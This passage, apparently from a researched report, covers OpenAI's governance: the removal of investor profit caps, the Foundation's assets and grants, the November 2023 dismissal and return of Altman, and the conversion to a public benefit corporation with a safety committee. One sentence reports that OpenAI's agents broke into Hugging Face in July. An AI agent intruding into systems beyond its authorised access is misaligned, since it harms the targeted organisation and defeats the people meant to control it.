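Investors also gave up their right to every dollar until they reached their caps, and now share with the Foundation from the first dollar. Compared with the old terms, they receive $221 billion less if OpenAI distributes $850 billion in total, and $6.4 trillion more if it distributes $10 trillion. The change therefore benefits the Foundation if OpenAI is a disappointment or an ordinary success, and investors if it earns more than any company ever has. OpenAI's founders designed the caps for that last case. Altman had once said that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe",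 and that no single group of investors should own that.

At very high valuations, the warrant narrows the gap between the Foundation's old claim and its new one but leaves most of it. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the old claim would be worth $4 trillion and the new one $1.3 trillion. Even if the warrant added shares worth several hundred billion dollars, the Foundation would still be about $2 trillion short. At $10 trillion, it would have to own 90% of the company to match its old claim.

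The comparison depends heavily on C. If C is $275 billion, as in 2023, the break-even point is about $372 billion, well below the roughly $500 billion at which the recapitalization valued OpenAI. But seven annual increases of 20% would raise C to about $985 billion, and each new investor would have added a new cap. The formula also doesn't account for timing, so a dollar in 2045 counts the same as a dollar today. The Foundation now shares in any payout from the beginning and could sell shares before OpenAI ever makes a profit, which makes the new terms more favourable to it than the table suggests.

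### What the Foundation owns and gives away

OpenAI reported in a tax filing that the Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a report by The New York Times, which obtained the filing. The nonprofit had started that year with about $14 million on hand. By estimated assets, it is now the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

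In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million, or 0.025% of what it owned at the end of the year. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits under a programme for community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The percentage is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its shares only in late October and can't pay grants with stock it hasn't sold. But its grants were also small before then. The nonprofit's tax filings show that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when most of the staff moved to the new company, and that it granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The 2024 grants included two for AI safety, $1 million to a safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, according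 to Observer.

The Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", its term for making the most of AI's benefits while limiting the risks, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme, which covers model safety, protection for young users and preparation for biological threats.

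No law requires the Foundation to give at any particular rate. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. But Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum.

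### Whether the exchange was fair

OpenAI defends the new terms partly on timing. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", while under the old terms it might have waited decades for its first payment. OpenAI also says that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Altman argued in May 2025 that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

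Obsolete replies that the caps would have cost investors nothing unless OpenAI did extremely well, so investors who fought to remove them must have thought that a real possibility. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion did depend on OpenAI lifting the limit on returns as well as restructuring, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. But investors didn't need to expect trillions to object to a cap of seven times their money, which a fast-growing company can reach. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a limit of 100 times the capital did little to hamper fundraising, but later investors had far tighter limits, which weakens his argument.

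Other critics say the nonprofit sold too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He valued control alone at 20–40% of the company, before counting the profits above the caps. But the Foundation kept control, so that part of his price may not apply. The claim to profits above the caps is the bigger loss. Obsolete works through a case, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. With caps of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have been entitled to nearly $30 trillion, compared with about $8 trillion from a 26% stake. Nobody can say how likely such a future is, but OpenAI raised money for years by telling people that something like it could happen.

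The nonprofit's right to all returns above the caps was probably worth less than critics assume, because they tend to treat the caps as fixed. OpenAI had already agreed to let Microsoft's cap grow by 20% a year, and it still needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. Investors able to supply that much could probably have negotiated looser caps again.

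## The nonprofit board's power over the business, and its use in November 2023

OpenAI's profit caps were one protection against investors, and the nonprofit's control of the business was another. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

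### The board's powers on paper

According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a management company that controlled the capped-profit company. Microsoft, the largest investor, held a minority economic interest and had no seat on the board.

*Non-profit motives*, an article written in the days after the dismissal, describes the board as answerable only to itself. A majority of directors could add or remove members, and the bylaws let them do so by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The directors also had the right to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

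The board had six directors in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three independent directors held no equity in the company, according to OpenAI (2023). A majority required four votes, so they could dismiss Altman only if one of his co-founders joined them.

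The board also depended on its managers for information. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, McCauley testified that she had believed the structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the directors informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer, Musk's expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its managers rather than running the organisation, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its most important duties. Part-time directors get much of their information about the organisation from the chief executive they have to evaluate.

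### The case against Altman

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which covers part of his sworn testimony of October 2025. He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked for supporting screenshots, and he gave them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

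Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her account of how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. He did not check it with anyone else because it "didn't occur" to him. He named several people the directors might want to talk to, but never discussed with the directors whether anyone had done so.

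Murati did have first-hand knowledge of one important allegation. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the company's internal deployment safety board. Sutskever had made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo in his memo, but he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

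The directors had grievances of their own. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information about that release and about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her trial testimony that there was no single cause and that the directors had acted on a pattern concerning his honesty and his resistance to their oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and of a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

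### Five days in November

The directors told Altman of their decision by video call around noon on Friday 17 November. In their public statement they wrote that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day. Three other people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

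Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of Altman's firing. The American Bazaar, citing his testimony, reports that within 24 hours Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg News reported on Saturday that Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital wanted Altman back.

That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were far more supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

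On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees then announced that they were resigning.

On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman to lead an in-house AI lab. The same day, 745 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Nadella told an interviewer that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would have a bigger role in OpenAI's governance, according to Fortune (2023).

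The two sides settled on the night of 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. In return for his reinstatement, Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct, and neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat.

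The nonprofit kept the same legal powers, but different people now held them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. It concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found nothing that required his removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024).

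WilmerHale criticised how the old directors had acted but accepted their motives. Taylor said they had acted in good faith but had not anticipated the instability that followed (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). They had also given Altman no chance to respond to their concerns (Gerut, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). The new board unanimously backed Altman in March 2024, and he rejoined it.

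A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to, and WilmerHale's published conclusion is consistent with that. People therefore overstate the result when they describe it as clearing Altman, as they often do. OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders can't compare the conclusion with the evidence. The distinction between trust and product safety is also less clear than it looks. If Murati's account is right, Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety review, and directors who suspect their chief executive of that can't be confident about safety even when the product is fine.

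### What people said under oath

In May 2026 the main participants testified, live or on video, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on his allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The testimony adds detail and some admissions, but no court has decided whose account is correct.

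Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and described him under oath as "creating chaos" and sometimes deceptive. But she also wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that the company would fall apart.

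Nadella also said the directors "never gave me a specific answer" when he asked why they had fired Altman, according to Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, though he agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds to fire a chief executive. He called the episode "amateur city". He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that the jury also saw texts in which he and Altman discussed new directors. Microsoft was therefore at least consulted on who would oversee its largest AI partner.

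Most of these witnesses had something at stake. Microsoft was a defendant, Murati has founded her own AI company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever also runs a rival company, but his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He is one of the more credible witnesses against Altman because he confirmed what he had written about him despite having a strong financial reason to protect OpenAI's reputation.

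### Why a lawful decision did not hold

The directors gave way because the employees, who accounted for almost all of the company's value, could leave. No court or investor overruled the board. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors held three of the four remaining votes and could have refused to resign.

A board that appoints a chief executive cannot make researchers work for that person. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for its computing power, and Microsoft was still paying its latest investment in stages. New investors would have been very unlikely to fund a lab without staff. Thrive Capital was also about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that the dismissal had put this sale at risk. An employee who owned 0.001% of the company held shares worth $860,000 at that price, and those shares might have become worthless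 if OpenAI collapsed.

Each possible loss made the others more likely. A researcher who wanted to stay would have had little reason to if most colleagues were leaving, and a supplier or investor would have had little reason to support a lab that its researchers had abandoned. Microsoft's offer then removed most of the drawbacks of leaving, because staff could expect to continue the same work with the same colleagues and plenty of computing power. After that, the directors had to take the threat in the letter seriously.

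If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would also have lost less than the nonprofit, which would have been left in control of an almost empty company. Nadella said in an interview at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He explained in court that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would have kept its position in the AI under development even if OpenAI had imploded.

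The directors' only remaining threat was to let OpenAI collapse. Its executives told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense under a Charter that puts the duty to humanity first, since a charity's directors may close a project that has become harmful. But closing OpenAI would have served the mission only if the work had then stopped or gone to more careful people. Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, who would probably have continued the same research at a listed company with no nonprofit above it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would be right, but he said it was "definitely" not right in November 2023.

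### Money or mistakes

One explanation is that money overrode the mission. OpenAI had built its structure to withstand investors. The first time the board used its main power against their wishes, the investors pushed for the chief executive's return and got it. Two of the three directors without equity lost their seats. Staff had a share sale at stake, and the company's largest backer offered them jobs.

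This explanation fits the outcome better than the dispute. The directors never told staff that they were choosing safety over profit, so employees did not knowingly choose the opposite. Murati, who shared many of the directors' complaints, still wanted Altman to stay. Shear, whom the directors chose as chief executive, showed an interest in commercialising OpenAI's products.

The other explanation is that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, and lost because they were poorly prepared. WilmerHale's findings support this, as does almost all the sworn testimony about the directors' reasons. Sutskever said that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had not warned Microsoft, secured the support of their interim chief executive, or prepared a public example to back up their accusation.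 McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees heard very little from the board.

Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. If the directors had consulted Microsoft or interviewed more executives, Altman would probably have found out, and Sutskever expected him to stop them. Publishing the screenshots might have exposed Murati and other sources. But the directors could have prepared a short account with two or three examples before that Friday, and they didn't have to stay vague for the sake of secrecy once Altman was gone.

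The evidence suggests that the directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted him, and that they had so few allies because they had prepared poorly. Money helps explain why they could not hold out for even a week with so little support. A traditional charity with an unpopular board can lose staff and donors and slowly rebuild. OpenAI needed hundreds of specialists, Microsoft's computers and a steady flow of capital at the same time, so its board had no time to win anyone over. A better explanation of the dismissal might have kept some researchers from signing the staff letter, but OpenAI would have been just as dependent on Microsoft.

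### What the employees' letter can show

About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter. This shows at least that they were willing to put their names to a demand that the directors resign, and that the directors found the threat believable. It is much weaker evidence of why they signed, because people with very different motives had reason to sign.

An employee who cared only about money would have signed to protect the tender offer. Someone devoted to the mission might have signed because a collapse would hand the work to Microsoft, or because the directors had given no good reason for the dismissal. Others may have admired Altman or followed their colleagues. Some may have been afraid to refuse; Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. A signature that colleagues can see is weaker evidence of opinion than a secret ballot.

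Sutskever's case shows how little can be inferred about any one person from a signature. He had argued for Altman's dismissal, and the memo shows his low opinion of Altman as a manager. He testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction, and that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend. His claim about the equity deserves some caution, given the size of his stake, but he had risked that stake a few days earlier by voting to dismiss Altman.

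To separate the motives, a researcher would need to know who signed before Microsoft made its offer and who signed after, and whether employees with large vested holdings signed sooner than recent recruits with almost nothing to sell. Even this would be difficult, because only about 25 people did not sign, and some of them may have been away, which leaves hardly anyone to compare the signatories with.

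## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the power that the nonprofit's directors had used to fire Altman. The company published that plan in December 2024, revised it in May 2025 and completed a third version on 28 October 2025. Under pressure from campaign groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom those groups had lobbied, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control and accepted special rules about safety. The nonprofit ended up with less power than before, but much more than OpenAI had first proposed.

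### Three versions of the plan

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its rights for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

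OpenAI wrote that people investing on this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. The founders had designed it that way, and the old company's operating agreement put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit".

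Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's intentions. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated separately for about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

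Two of OpenAI's competitors wanted to stop the plan. Musk, who owns xAI, was already suing, and Meta wrote to Bonta asking him to block the conversion, The News International reported. Other opponents were not competitors. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI had not explained who would hold the voting rights, and he worried that a separate, well-funded charity would give the PBC an excuse to become a "normal company". Some former employees also opposed the plan in a court brief.

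Two coalitions focused on the attorneys general. The organisers of Not For Private Gain include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and members of the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Not For Private Gain argued in an April 2025 open letter that OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, not to build AGI, and that the nonprofit would therefore give up its purpose if it gave up control over how OpenAI develops AGI, however much money it received in return. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, also pressed Bonta to intervene.

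On 5 May 2025, Taylor announced that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control of the business after all and would be a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025). He credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI still planned to remove the limits on investors' returns.

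Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Altman also said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). The December plan had combined ordinary shares with an end to nonprofit control, but SoftBank, OpenAI's biggest new investor, was willing to invest with the nonprofit still in control.

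Not For Private Gain (2025) replied within days that "control" could mean very little. The nonprofit had previously managed the business and could direct everyday decisions, whereas a controlling shareholder can usually only elect and remove directors and vote on major transactions. A PBC's directors must also balance profit against mission, no matter who elected them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice.

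The group asked the attorneys general to require that the PBC's certificate of incorporation include a primary duty to the mission. It also wanted either the nonprofit to be able to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives, or some other body to be able to enforce the duty. The final terms included part of what the group asked for.

| | December 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
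| Control of the business | The PBC's own board | The nonprofit, by means OpenAI did not specify | The OpenAI Foundation, through Class N shares |
| Duty of the PBC's directors | Balance mission and profit | Balance mission and profit, unless OpenAI added something stronger | Mission alone on safety and security; balance on everything else |
| Safety and Security Committee | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A Foundation committee that can halt releases |
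| Limits on returns | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |

### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI accepted California's conditions in the MOU of 27 October 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025). Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents overlap heavily. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and cites matching paragraphs in both documents for nearly every term it discusses. Clause numbers below refer to the California MOU.

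The most important promise, in clause 8, is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware required the same. Suppose a new model seems ready, but some researchers want another month of tests, which would cost the company $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the possible harm, but OpenAI's directors must leave the shareholders' loss out of the decision.

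This rule is much stronger than the duty under Delaware's PBC law to balance interests, but neither state fully defined a safety or security issue. The term covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but a board could treat the pace of releases, advertising or lobbying as business matters and go back to balancing interests. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule in particular for not covering lobbying.

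The rule's other weakness is that directors, though forbidden to release a model for the shareholders' sake, can still believe that what is good for OpenAI's revenue is good for the world. OpenAI has argued for years that its mission depends on capital and on staying at the frontier. A director who may consider only the mission can therefore reason that a costly delay would harm humanity by leaving less careful companies ahead.

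Under clauses 3 and 4, the PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the Charter, which promises to assist a careful rival. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". OpenAI's principles of April 2026 omit the promise to assist a rival. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI has not put it there.

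The PBC must let the Foundation use OpenAI's research, models and staff free of charge where the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides (clause 13). The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year (clause 17), which is more than Delaware's PBC law requires.

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent (clause 15). The PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers must together train directors who sit on both boards on their separate duties every year (clause 21).

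The MOU gives the attorneys general regular meetings with the Foundation's directors and the PBC's senior managers (clause 18). They also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a reduction of the Foundation's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California (clause 19). Bonta can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't give him a veto, so if he objected and OpenAI went ahead, he would have to go to court.

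OpenAI cannot cancel the MOU without California's written consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute about it. Bonta also agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, including its claim that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. That condition could matter if someone later shows that OpenAI hid something important.

### How Class N shares keep control with the Foundation

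The Foundation owns common shares and Class N shares in OpenAI Group PBC. The common shares give it a claim on the company's value, like any other common shareholder's. The Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. As long as the Foundation holds Class N shares, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the company or its main assets, issue more Class N shares or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors.

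The Foundation's right to choose the board is separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell all its shares and still choose the board. Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar of EyesOnOpenAI present this as a risk that future shareholders should know about. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that if OpenAI were listed, a charity with no financial stake could control the company and would have to put its mission above the share price.

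Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate allows this by a two-thirds vote, for up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must be in favour. If it has sold its stake, two-thirds is enough. The Foundation's common shares therefore give the board some protection, and the Foundation weakens its control a little whenever it sells some to pay for grants. But it would still choose the replacement for any director that shareholders removed.

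The nonprofit's special voting rights may have begun as a defence against Musk's hostile takeover bid. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such rights for that purpose. The group adds that if most directors are loyal to the PBC in practice, Class N shares mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. The PBC's October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of its non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which summarises the analysis Schizer prepared as Musk's expert witness. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

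If the PBC's board consists of the nine people who also sit on the Foundation's, including Altman, it has eight non-employee directors. Six of them would have to vote to dismiss him. Suppose only four did, but the two Foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board agreed with them. Those six would be a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, so they could remove two of Altman's supporters from the PBC's board and then dismiss him by four votes to two. A majority of the Foundation's directors can therefore still dismiss Altman, but only through a public fight with their fellow directors, and investors and staff would have more time to react than they had in 2023.

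### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, according to OpenAI (2024). Taylor chaired it, and Altman was one of its first members. Its powers have since grown. The MOU keeps the committee under the Foundation and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security (clause 9). The committee can demand safeguards or stop a release even when a model meets OpenAI's published risk thresholds (clause 11).

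The chair of the Safety and Security Committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC. He can attend all meetings of its board and board committees, and must receive the same information as its directors (clause 10). The directors who dismissed Altman had depended on him and his managers for much of what they knew about the company. Kolter's rights should reduce that dependence, although the PBC's directors also rely on what managers tell them.

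Outsiders do not know the exact extent of the committee's powers, because the MOU defines them by reference to a resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain also doubts that a few part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts of their own. It adds that the committee may be biased towards speed, because its parent organisation, the Foundation, holds a warrant that pays out only if the share price rises steeply.

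### The Foundation's first year

The OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, to both boards in July 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing the month before. Altman had called a listing "the most likely path" on the day of the recapitalization, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Vélez and Vince's experience running large listed companies would suit that plan.

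The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano joined its board and safety committee in September and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed early work on training models from human feedback, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

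Christiano has warned of a real risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future, and says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. A company that wanted a compliant safety committee would have been unlikely to choose him. But he is only one member, and he joined soon after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI badly needed to reassure people.

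His appointment also met the one-year deadline in Clause 14, which required "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's description of its structure had said that a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that someone would leave the PBC's board. If one of the original eight directors had done so, two of the eight would have been outside the PBC's board. Instead the Foundation added three people, so two of its eleven directors are outside it. Delaware's summary requires only two such directors, so the Foundation met the requirement, but with more overlap between the boards than the original wording suggested.

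The Foundation drew much of its senior staff from the company it controls. By March 2026 an OpenAI co-founder ran its work on AI resilience, and a former OpenAI vice-president, Anna Makanju, was about to lead its work with civil society. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director, according to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026). Not For Private Gain had made appointing an independent chief executive with safety expertise one of its five tests for the year.

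### The critics' report card

A year after the deal, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI on its duties under the law and the MOU. It appears to be the work of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. Its writers cite their own May 2026 letter to Bonta and link to a document stored in the same web space as the coalition's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. The coalition has asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it, so the card is part of a campaign and not an independent audit.

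The writers conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control "but not the intent". Their best evidence is the directors' outside interests. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company from which OpenAI may buy electricity. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. These interests don't prove that any contract was bad for OpenAI. But OpenAI counts both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors, and under clause 15 the board they sit on decides who is independent.

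Their safety grade is less reliable. They write that OpenAI dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring. The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings did lose the word "safely" in the 2024 change that Willison found. But the word was already missing from the version of the mission OpenAI was using by 2019 and from the legal purpose quoted in Not For Private Gain's open letter, so the change brought the tax filings into line with older wording.

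It also left the nonprofit's legal duties unchanged. Clause 3 preserves the mission in the certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's officials describe that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The loss of a commitment in the capped-profit company's operating agreement has drawn less notice but may matter more. That agreement committed the business to ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed", and put that above profit in every decision. Clause 8 replaces this with a rule that covers only safety and security decisions.

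The writers also say that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, including its Preparedness team. OpenAI disputes that it dissolved the Preparedness team and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The writers also claim that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, but the MOU contains no such clause, though clause 13 lets the Foundation call on the PBC's staff. Proper funding was one of Not For Private Gain's tests, and the state could have made it a condition.

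### Whether the nonprofit was better off

Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and the business moving together. This argument has some merit, because the independent directors of 2023 knew too little about the company and had almost no allies in it, and people who sit on both boards should be better informed. But the same nine people now have to switch between a duty to humanity alone and, on matters other than safety, a duty that includes shareholders, and they are responsible for removing themselves if they balance the two badly.

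Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the first plan. It particularly criticized the loss of the profit caps and of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI. The new terms removed that option, leaving the Foundation with its safety powers and the right to choose directors.

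The state attorneys general supervise nonprofits but not PBCs, so they lost some authority over OpenAI when the nonprofit stopped managing the business. But they gained scheduled meetings and specific promises to enforce. According to Not For Private Gain, they may supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before.

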